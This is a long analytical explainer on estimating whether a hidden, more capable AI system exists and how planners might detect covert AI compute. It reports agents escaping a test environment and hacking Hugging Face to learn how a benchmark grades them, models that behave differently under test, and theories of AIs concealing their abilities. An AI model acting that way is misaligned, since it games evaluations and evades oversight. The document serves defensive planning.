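# How to tell whether a more capable AI system already exists, and how to prepare defences without knowing

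## Four ways a capable AI system can exist unnoticed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and some systems can do things that even their developers have not noticed. A system able to do serious harm may therefore exist before the people who defend power grids, hospitals, banks or laboratories hear of it. Analysts try to judge from indirect evidence whether this has happened, but planners have to choose defences before they know.

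In December 2026, a security planner is likely to encounter the question as newspapers phrase it: does artificial general intelligence (AGI) exist yet? AGI loosely means a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. The question is not useful for planning, because people who agree on most of the facts about current systems still give opposite answers.

### The dispute over AGI

Companies already define AGI very differently. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, set a much lower bar earlier in 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion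 dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra that September, Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Academics disagree too. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They rank the evidence in tiers, much as people judge one another. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, the lowest tier is literacy and adequate conversation, the next is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary science. Leading models meet the lower two, and Chen and colleagues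 see no reason to require the highest of a machine, since few humans reach it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this confuses scores on well-known tasks with intelligence. They argue that intelligence used to mean reaching goals across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have quietly lowered the standard.

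This dispute is partly about how well current models cope with novelty, but mostly about what "AGI" means. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, withholds the label from any system that must take in the whole internet to learn. A planner gains little by picking a side, because a model that never meets Bach's standard could still break into a hospital's computer systems.

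### Asking about a task instead

It is more useful to ask whether any existing system can do a particular task T. Here, a *capable system* is one that can already do a specified harmful or strategically decisive task.

Suppose T is to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and build a working exploit for it (code that turns the flaw into an attack), largely without human help. A system that can do T already exists. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above the "Critical" threshold of its safety framework for this ability, and Business Standard reports that during testing the model found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the engine inside Google's browser. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building skill, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Someone can accept all of this and still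 deny that Astra is AGI.

A harder task would be to break into the control systems of a regional power grid and hold them for a week with no human help. Published scores do not show whether a model could do this. A perfect score on ExploitBench establishes only a minimum for a model's skill, which could be higher, and building an exploit is only one step in a long operation against people who fight back. A planner can therefore be sure about the easier task and quite unsure about the harder one, and each answer points to different defences.

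The wording of T also has to specify the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it when the testing software deleted the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when the software kept it. Both runs used the same weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. The assessment therefore has to cover the whole system, meaning the model together with its memory, tools and instructions.

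A single demonstration would show that a more capable AI system exists, but ruling one out means making a claim about every system, including those no outsider has listed.

### How a system comes to exist, and what it leaves behind

Work on a new model begins with a *training run*. A data centre full of specialised chips spends weeks or months adjusting a huge set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model predicts text well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes this stage, called pretraining, which creates abilities that are hard to predict, from the later techniques that draw those abilities out. One such technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks.

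A large training run is difficult to hide completely. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, and an order of that size involves a chip maker, builders, an electricity supplier and many engineers. But size is a poor guide to ability, so an analyst who watched only for record-sized runs would miss capable models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (total arithmetic operations) in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used less than that for most of the models it released in 2026, and far less for many of them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

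The same article gives figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on how much can change after pretraining. Three OpenAI models had almost the same error at predicting text, about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. But on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Most of that improvement came from later training, so the date of a pretraining run is weak evidence of when a dangerous ability appeared.

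Once training ends, the model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with access can copy it, leaving little trace beyond access logs and network traffic. Running the copy still takes chips and electricity, though much less than training did.

Developers then estimate what the model can do with a *capability evaluation*, a set of tasks with rules for scoring. Published scores are the easiest trace for an outsider to find, but they are imprecise. METR, a group in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the programming jobs they can finish, counted in the hours a human would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. The international safety report also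 found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as relayed in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A developer's own staff use a model before its release, and sometimes they use one that is never released. Much of this *internal use* now involves *agents*, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps. An agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, often using a browser or a code editor. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and contributed to more than 90% of it.

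Outsiders see almost none of this work directly, but it can show up in a company's accounts. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, it disclosed that the value of its own Claude use, at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Agents that act beyond the company's own machines leave traces in other people's server logs and sometimes in the damage they do.

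### Undisclosed, unrecognised, covert, uncontrolled

An *undisclosed system* is one whose developer knows what it can do but has not told the public or the government. Anthropic had not told the public about Mythos before a leak in spring 2026, which Zvi's *AI #162* describes. An *unrecognised system* has greater abilities than its developer or testers believe, even if everyone knows that it exists. A *covert project* is a development effort that someone, usually a state, deliberately hides, including its staff and computing facilities. An *uncontrolled system* runs or acts where no responsible person knows of it or directs it. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident that CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* mentions.

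| Case | Who knows | What traces remain | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed system | The developer's leaders and the staff who build, test or use it | Internal test results and logs, company accounts, leaks, results too good for any public model | Employees who speak up, auditors with access, regulators who can demand answers |
| Unrecognised system | Nobody knows the full ability, though many may know the model | Odd test results, surprises in daily use, feats by users that the developer cannot explain | The developer, outside testers, ordinary users, attackers |
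| Covert project | The sponsor, the project's staff, perhaps a few suppliers | Chip purchases, construction, power and cooling, specialists who stop publishing | Intelligence services, chip makers, grid operators, analysts of satellite images |
| Uncontrolled system | No responsible person, at least for a time | Unexplained computing bills, strange network traffic, stolen accounts, damage | Cloud companies, network defenders, victims |

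The four cases can overlap. A secret state laboratory may build a system more capable than its sponsors realise, and a developer may lose track of an agent it uses internally. It still helps to distinguish the cases, because each calls for a different search. For example, satellite photographs may reveal a hidden data centre, but they can't reveal an untested ability in a product with millions of users.

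### Power that the makers fail to see

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines an extreme version of the unrecognised case. It calls an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if every member agreed to try. In *unrecognized prepotence*, the development team deploys such a system without foreseeing these effects.

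Developers may unknowingly deploy a system that is already prepotent, because they never checked or their check went wrong. A system may also become prepotent after deployment without its developers noticing, because they lack information about how it now interacts with the world, ignore the information they have, or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Critch and Krueger also describe a related case in which no single team is to blame. One group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, another publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system acquires the algorithm.

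None of this requires general intelligence. A virus can kill a far cleverer animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger argue that, similarly, very fast replication, great skill at manipulating people, or research ability beyond that of the world's scientists and engineers might each be enough. Failing to notice a system's power adds another danger, since the team will have designed its safety measures for a weaker system. The system's behaviour may also hide its abilities, which need not mean that it has intentions. Critch and Krueger suggest that this could happen through planning by the system, or simply because a selection process favours systems whose dangerous skills do not show.

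The argument is conceptual and includes no real system as an example. Prepotence is also a far higher bar than most tasks a planner would write down. But the mechanism also applies to lesser abilities, and later experience makes it easier to believe. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining, and that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model past a certain level. He concedes that the next level may bring further abilities and that "we may not be testing for them today". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. With tens of thousands of agents at work inside a single company, a system can also start to affect the world well before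 its public release.

### What is already established

At least one developer has a model stronger than those the public can use, which answers the mild form of the planner's question. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart of its own progress, published in November, shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

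No comparable public evidence exists for the strong form, a hidden superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said that the "singularity", the point past which humans can't predict AI progress, has arrived. But Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk based his claim on public events, namely hacks by AI systems and newly solved mathematical problems. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that the Hugging Face hack resulted from careless isolation of the test environment and had nothing to do with superintelligence. That is a fair answer to Musk, but it concerns a known system, so it isn't evidence against a secret one elsewhere.

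The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice the singularity as it happened. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return and everything looks as it did before. Silence is more reassuring in some of the four cases than in others. It is stronger evidence about a listed company, where thousands of employees could leak, than about a state laboratory, which has fewer ways to leak. It offers little reassurance about an ability that nobody has tested for, because nobody would know to report it.

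## Estimating the probability that one exists

The more likely a capable system was to have left a visible sign by now, the more seeing none should reassure a planner. The planner can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The calculation

An *indicator* is an observation that is more likely if a capable system exists than if it doesn't, such as an employee's leak or a hack that no known model could have carried out. To use one, an analyst needs three estimates. The *prior*, p, is the probability that the system exists, judged without the indicator. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the indicator would have appeared by now if the system existed. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that the indicator would have appeared by now if no such system existed.

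If the indicator has not appeared, the probability that the system exists is

p(1−d) / (p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f))

If it has appeared, the probability is

pd / (pd + (1−p)f)

Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% probability that the system exists (p), and the indicator appears 50% of the time if it does (d) and 5% of the time if it doesn't (f). Out of 1,000 worlds that look the same to the analyst at the start, the system exists in 200. The indicator is absent in 100 of those and in 760 of the 800 worlds without the system, so not seeing it lowers the probability to 100 in 860, or about 12%. The indicator appears in the other 100 worlds with the system and in 40 without it, so seeing it raises the probability to 100 in 140, or about 71%.

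With the same prior and false-alarm rate, other detection probabilities give very different answers:

| Detection probability | Probability after silence | Probability after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |

When d is 5%, the indicator is just as likely without the system as with it, so it carries no information. With a lower false-alarm rate, a signal would be informative, but silence would still be weak evidence. If d is 5% and f is 0.5%, a signal again gives a probability of 71%, while silence still leaves it at about 19%. The LessWrong essay *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives the general result that if the ratio of d to f stays fixed while d shrinks towards zero, the effect of silence on the probability also shrinks to zero.

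Errors in f matter mainly after a signal. Raising f from 5% to 20% in the original example cuts the probability after a signal from 71% to 38%, but raises the probability after silence only from 12% to 14%. An analyst should therefore put the most effort into estimating d when there has been no signal, and f when there has been one.

The detection probability, d, also depends on the system's age. If leaks occur at a steady rate and the first takes one year on average, d is about 8% for a system that is a month old and 86% for one that is two years old. The absence of leaks is therefore stronger evidence against an old system than against a new one. Nobody has measured d for hidden AI systems. Safeguards modelling for nuclear inspection aims at about 90%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), but even that figure is a target.

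### Indicators that fail together

An analyst will usually watch several indicators. Suppose two of them, each with a detection probability of 50%, have both detected nothing. If they are independent, both would miss a real system only a quarter of the time, and the probability that one exists falls from 20% to about 6.5%. But the same act of concealment could block both. For instance, a developer's secrecy order could stop employees from talking and also keep test scores off the company's website. Both indicators would then miss the system half the time, and the probability falls only to about 12%. If five such indicators detect nothing, the probability falls to about 1% if they are independent, but stays above 10% if the same secrecy order covers them all.

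The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, faced this problem. Ships listened for 31 days without hearing the underwater beacon on either of the aircraft's two flight recorders. The French investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, given all the searches that had failed to find it. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. They gave the sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they were so close together that both would survive or both would fail, it was 72%. The analysts used a weighted average of 77%, with three quarters of the weight on the 72% figure.

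The wreck was found in April 2011 in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed. The team had worried about this and drawn a second map that assumed the beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map.

Weighting the two AI indicators in the same way, with a one-in-four chance that they are independent, gives about 11%, which is barely better than a single indicator. Before adding an indicator, an analyst should ask whether one person's decision could suppress it along with the others. Chip orders and staff leaks make a better pair than staff leaks and published scores, because a developer's secrecy order does not bind the chip maker's other customers or the local electricity company.

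Stone and colleagues later reconsidered how they had handled the beacons. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), they recommend estimating the location of the wreck and the failure of the beacons jointly, so that each day without a signal also counts as evidence that the beacons have failed. For an AI example, suppose an analyst relies on leaks and thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer has shut them off completely, so that neither true nor false stories get out. If leaks remain possible, the chance d that one would reveal an existing system is 90%. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability that a system exists from 20% to about 11% and raises the probability that leaks are shut off from 40% to 46%. If the system does exist despite the silence, there is an 87% chance that leaks are shut off.

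### Choosing the prior

People who feel they know nothing often start at 50%, but this choice strongly affects the result. With d at 50% and f at 5%, a prior of 50% becomes 34% after silence and 91% after a signal, while a prior of 5% becomes 3% after silence and 34% after a signal. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) shows that "agnostic" assumptions can also favour one answer in searches for alien life. When the calculation treated every value of the unknown rates as equally likely, nine observations without a detection were strong evidence that life was absent, but reaching tenfold odds that life was present took 12,366 observations, all positive.

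A better starting point is how often organisations have held an important ability in secret, and for how long. Cryptography offers two well-documented cases. At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in January 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This idea is now called public-key cryptography and protects most internet traffic. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, according to Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. It was essentially the RSA algorithm, which academics published in 1977. At IBM, the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by tracing how a chosen difference between two messages carries through to the encrypted text. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against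 attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reports that they kept quiet about it after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA).

| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders published it | Insiders' account appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea, GCHQ | January 1970 | 1976 (6 years) | December 1997 (nearly 28 years) |
| RSA-type method, GCHQ | November 1973 | April 1977 (over 3 years) | December 1997 (24 years) |
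| Differential cryptanalysis, IBM and NSA | By 1974 | 1990 (about 16 years) | 1994 (about 20 years) |

Anyone who assumed that nobody had these abilities was therefore wrong for 3 to 16 years. Each period ended when outsiders rediscovered the ability, years before the insiders gave their own accounts. This suggests that leaks are unlikely to reveal a covert state project and that outsiders would take a long time to find out about it. A commercial AI developer has less reason to hold back as long, because it makes money by selling what its models can do and several rivals are trying to build the same thing.

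These cases are a biased sample. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such secrets only once keeping them clearly brings no further benefit. GCHQ did not release Ellis's own history, which O'Reilly dates to 1987, until 1 December 1997, a few days after Ellis had died, according to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Secrets that are still useful are missing from the list, so the known cases probably understate how long secrets can last. Similarly, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) notes that the best spies inside organisations may never be found, which leads organisations to underestimate how many there are. Historians also retell secrets that lasted for decades and forget those that leaked within a week, which biases the sample in the other direction. A proper base rate would also need a count of the years in which no agency was hiding anything important, and nobody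 has made one.

Research on software flaws corrects part of this. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon, a researcher at RAND, analysed 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. To include flaws that were still secret when the study ended, Ablon used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock.

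Those figures come from one group, and a flaw is much easier to keep secret than a data centre. Lifetimes are probably shorter now that models such as Astra can find flaws themselves. But the flaws went unnoticed in widely used products, so they are a reasonable comparison for an unrecognised ability in a public model.

The prior depends on how often secret leads arise and how long they last. If some organisation gets ahead of public knowledge on a task like T about λ times a year, and the secret lasts L years on average, the chance that at least one such secret exists today is 1 − e^(−λL), provided the cases arise independently. One case per decade, kept secret for two years, gives 18%, close to the 20% in the worked example. At the same rate, the chance is 45% if the secret lasts six years and 2.5% if it lasts three months. Analysts who disagree about the prior may be disagreeing about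 L, which they can argue about with evidence.

It also helps to divide the prior among the four cases, because silence affects them differently. Stone and colleagues did something similar with the crash, mixing three accounts of where the aircraft might have come down with weights of 35%, 35% and 30%. They defended such subjective weights on the ground that nobody can rerun a crash 1,000 times and count the results. Here is an AI version with invented figures, treating the cases as separate:

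| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a visible sign by now | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed system | 8% | 70% | 2.7% |
| Unrecognised system | 6% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Covert project with a capable system | 5% | 30% | 4.0% |
| Uncontrolled system | 1% | 50% | 0.6% |
| No capable system | 80% | 5% | 86.6% |

The total falls from 20% to about 13%, but the unrecognised system becomes slightly more likely and now makes up almost half of the remaining risk. Reporting only the total would hide this change, which is the most useful result.

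### A system that hides perfectly

Some people make the bolder claim that a superhuman system already exists and hides perfectly. Perfect hiding means that d equals f, so rumours and false alarms are as frequent as they would be without the system. Both formulas then return the prior unchanged, so silence, however long, is not evidence for or against the claim.

The legal scholar John Danaher makes the philosophical case for taking this possibility seriously. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well, or conceals its abilities, until people can no longer stop it. Danaher's paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* points out that if an AI can do this, one may have done it already. It compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that humans understand too little to conclude from apparently pointless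 suffering that there is no God. In both arguments, the being is so far beyond human understanding that ordinary observations stop counting as evidence about it.

Two mathematical arguments seem to support the claim. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. A model that can draw every distinction the evaluator draws, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as the weaker model would. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from Rice's theorem that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". Under that theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

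Neither result proves the claim. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works on all programs, but people can still establish what a particular program does, and the theorem doesn't address how probable a hidden superintelligence is. Mahran's proof covers only replies to a test, so it doesn't apply to evidence such as electricity bills or chip orders. Mahran also shows that if the evaluator checks channels against each other, a model that controls one channel can hide only what the channels outside its influence fail to pick up.

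That leaves the prior, which the need for hardware lowers. In *Would we know if AGI is already born?*, the blogger silverjaanus notes that a frontier model takes up several terabytes, which would take about three days to download over a fast home connection. If the model were spread across ordinary phones and computers, generating a single sentence could take hours. silverjaanus rejects these objections, arguing that "we only guard the doors we can imagine" and that a model might compress itself or escape by a route nobody has thought of. That is possible, but each extra assumption makes the scenario less likely. The hardware objection also has limits, because Epoch AI's survey of data centres misses many smaller sites and often cannot identify who uses the ones it finds, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*.

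The absence of weaker predecessors is a stronger objection than the need for hard­ware.

A system can't hide perfectly until it is extremely capable. Earlier versions would have acted, or tried to hide, with less skill, and somebody would probably have noticed. Bostrom suggests that an AI might briefly fail to realise that it needs to deceive, but could quickly cover this up. The claim therefore requires either that the system went suddenly from hiding badly to hiding perfectly without anyone noticing, or that a laboratory's staff concealed the weaker versions. But a laboratory has employees and suppliers, so its d is higher than f, and the absence of reports is again evidence against this second possibility.

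Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that enough hardware is running without anyone asking what it is for. If so, the analyst gives a 10% chance that a leap in capability has happened unseen, and if both are true, a 10% chance that it has been concealed flawlessly ever since. Multiplying the three gives a prior of 0.1%. These figures are guesses, and doubling all three raises the prior to 0.8%.

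Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. He says Bostrom's idea leads to absurdity, because it gives us reason to suspect every machine that seems harmless, much as Hume's scepticism gives us reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. He also says that if Bostrom is right, people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already crossed the threshold. The charge of absurdity is weaker now than when Danaher made it. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to approximately imitate weaker ones, so testing a known model for hidden ability is now ordinary. These experiments don't show that a system could hide its ability perfectly from everyone. A planner can give that possibility a small fixed probability, and should spend the search budget on systems that hide imperfectly.

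### Common errors

Treating silence as proof means setting d at 100%. In the *Discussion* of the Air France paper, A. H. Welsh (2014) observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out areas already searched. Stone and colleagues guarded against this by capping their sensors' detection probability at 90%, because past searches had shown that manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. An AI analyst can apply a similar cap to any indicator that has never been tested on a real hidden system.

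The opposite error is to count silence as evidence of a plot. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives the example of Earl Warren, a California politician who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. The lack of sabotage would be evidence of a plot only if sabotage were more likely without a plot than with one. Silverjaanus passes on a similar speculation, that a hidden mind makes chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry" to appear stupid, but ordinary models make such mistakes anyway.

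Analysts also count one rumour several times. In the worked example, a signal is ten times as likely if the system exists, so seeing it raises the probability from 20% to 71%. If three newspapers quote the same anonymous employee and an analyst treats them as three independent signals, the probability rises to 99.6%. Analysts can avoid this error by tracing each report to its origin and counting origins instead of reports.

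The hardest error to catch is failing to consider the true explanation. IBM's designers published the DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness, or "trap door". Coppersmith explains that the designers had strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, and that explaining how would have revealed the technique. The victim of a hack can also misjudge the motive. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to work out how a benchmark would grade them.

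An omitted explanation makes f too low, so an alarm looks more convincing than it is. It can also make d too high. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before they found any debris from Flight 447, and Stone and colleagues could not explain why it took so long. They assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us" and continued with the calculation.

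## Searching for hidden computing facilities

A government can order the staff of a covert project to keep quiet, but the project still needs chips, electricity and cooling. The invented figures above include a 30% chance that such a project has left a visible sign. The real chance depends heavily on the facility's size.

Analysts compare facilities in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each search method works as sites get smaller.

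### Chip production and sales records

The search can start at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An analyst can therefore estimate how many chips exist and subtract those with known owners.

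The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips unexplained. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

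Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate survey, Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15% of the chips, or about three million. The survey covered only sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so the 15% figure shouldn't be used as a detection probability. Many of the remaining chips are presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to list, rather than hidden.

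Sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred from smuggling assumed to have gone undetected. US rules require exporters to trace a chip's final user, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on the resellers and distributors in between.

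Even factory records can mislead about where chips are going. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but the failure was in identifying who would end up with them.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for a deal under which the United States and China would inspect each other's chip factories and data centres. The group estimates that if China started a competent diversion effort a year before the deal, it could have hidden between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing by the time the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate comes from a supplement to the proposal,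 quoted in a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the American side is also competent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses a round figure near the top of the range, with 98.5% of chips traceable and 1.5% hidden.

The interval would mean about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The forecasters' median for the hidden project is much larger, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because they expect the world to have far more chips by the time of the deal. It also leaves out the chance that someone finds the project later. No such deal is in force today, and the smuggling estimate suggests that the share a state could divert now may well be higher.

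### Electricity, cooling and satellite images

An AI data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company could therefore pick out a 10 MW site from its billing records, but it would also pick out aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of them drawing up to 500 MW. Smaller sites are even less distinctive, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

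| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Between 335 and 1,325 data centres, plus heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size businesses |

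Getting power records also requires the electricity company's help, which a hostile state would not allow. The operator can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. That looks suspicious in itself, but it may not for much longer if governments encourage data centres to supply their own electricity.

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Epoch AI looks for candidate sites in news reports and satellite images, then checks them against building permits and company documents. It measures the chillers and cooling towers to estimate how much power a site can use. The method works well on large sites because they have much more cooling equipment than is usual for buildings of their size. A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

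The best-known test of the method used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that the number rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better unpublished methods. Four misses are also very few, since a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

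Infrared images can show whether a building is running. The British company SatVu offers them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu plans to monitor steel and cement works the same way, and these also give off heat, so a hot roof alone does not identify a data centre. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they have to enter the airspace of the country being searched, and their pictures show only the outside of the building.

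All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks normal may still draw an odd amount of power. This is reasonable for an undisguised site, but a state that puts its cluster in an old mine with its own generators defeats both methods at once. Similarly, a single secrecy order can stop both leaks and published test scores.

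### On the seabed

A state might also try to put the chips under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, delivered by submarine cable to between 75 and 100 sealed pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of sea floor. Microsoft's best-known underwater trial, which ended in 2020, used one pod and 240 kW.

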